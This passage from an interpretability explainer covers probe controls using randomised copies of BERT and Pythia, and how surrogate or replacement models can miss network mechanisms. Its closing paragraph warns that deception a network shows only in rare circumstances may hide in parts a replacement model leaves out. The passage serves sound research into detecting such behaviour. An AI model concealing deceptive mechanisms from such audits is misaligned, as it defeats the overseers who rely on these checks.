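| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer did better | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia with 160 million parameters | Far better, even before the first layer | Significantly better in the final layers |

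The sentiment probes were not good evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, because much of the information was already in the words and random layers passed it on. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and the differences from the random copies did grow in later layers.

The geography trial shows why the choice of control matters. Its random copies kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. Those representations alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. Comparing the network only with guessing would have attributed to its trained layers geographic information that was already in the word representations. Other controls, each testing something different, randomise one block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained network.

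The same control applies to these trials, although they did not involve interchange interventions. The non-linear maps that fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly would fail it. Passing the control is weaker evidence than failing it, because the network may encode information that it does not use.

### Mechanisms missing from the surrogate

All these tests check whether a step in the surrogate has a counterpart in the network, so they can miss parts of the network that the surrogate lacks. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. A mechanism may be present in the network but absent from its proxy, which here is the surrogate.

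The four-input network shows how this can happen. Suppose x3 is 0 in all the data used to build and test a surrogate. The rule "yes if x1 and x2 are both 1" then matches the network exactly on those data. It also has an IIA of 100% for h1, because h2 is 0 for every choice of base and source inputs. An auditor would find that the rule doesn't use x3 or x4. But the network still contains h2, which will turn on for any input where x3 and x4 are both 1.

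If a replacement model for a language model misses a mechanism, that mechanism could be in the error terms or in attention heads that nobody has replaced. This is especially concerning when people search the replacement model for signs of deception, which a network might show only in rare circumstances. They can test a suspicious feature by intervening on the original network to see whether it has the predicted effect. But if they find no such feature, they have nothing to test and need to examine the network itself, including the parts that the replacement model leaves out.
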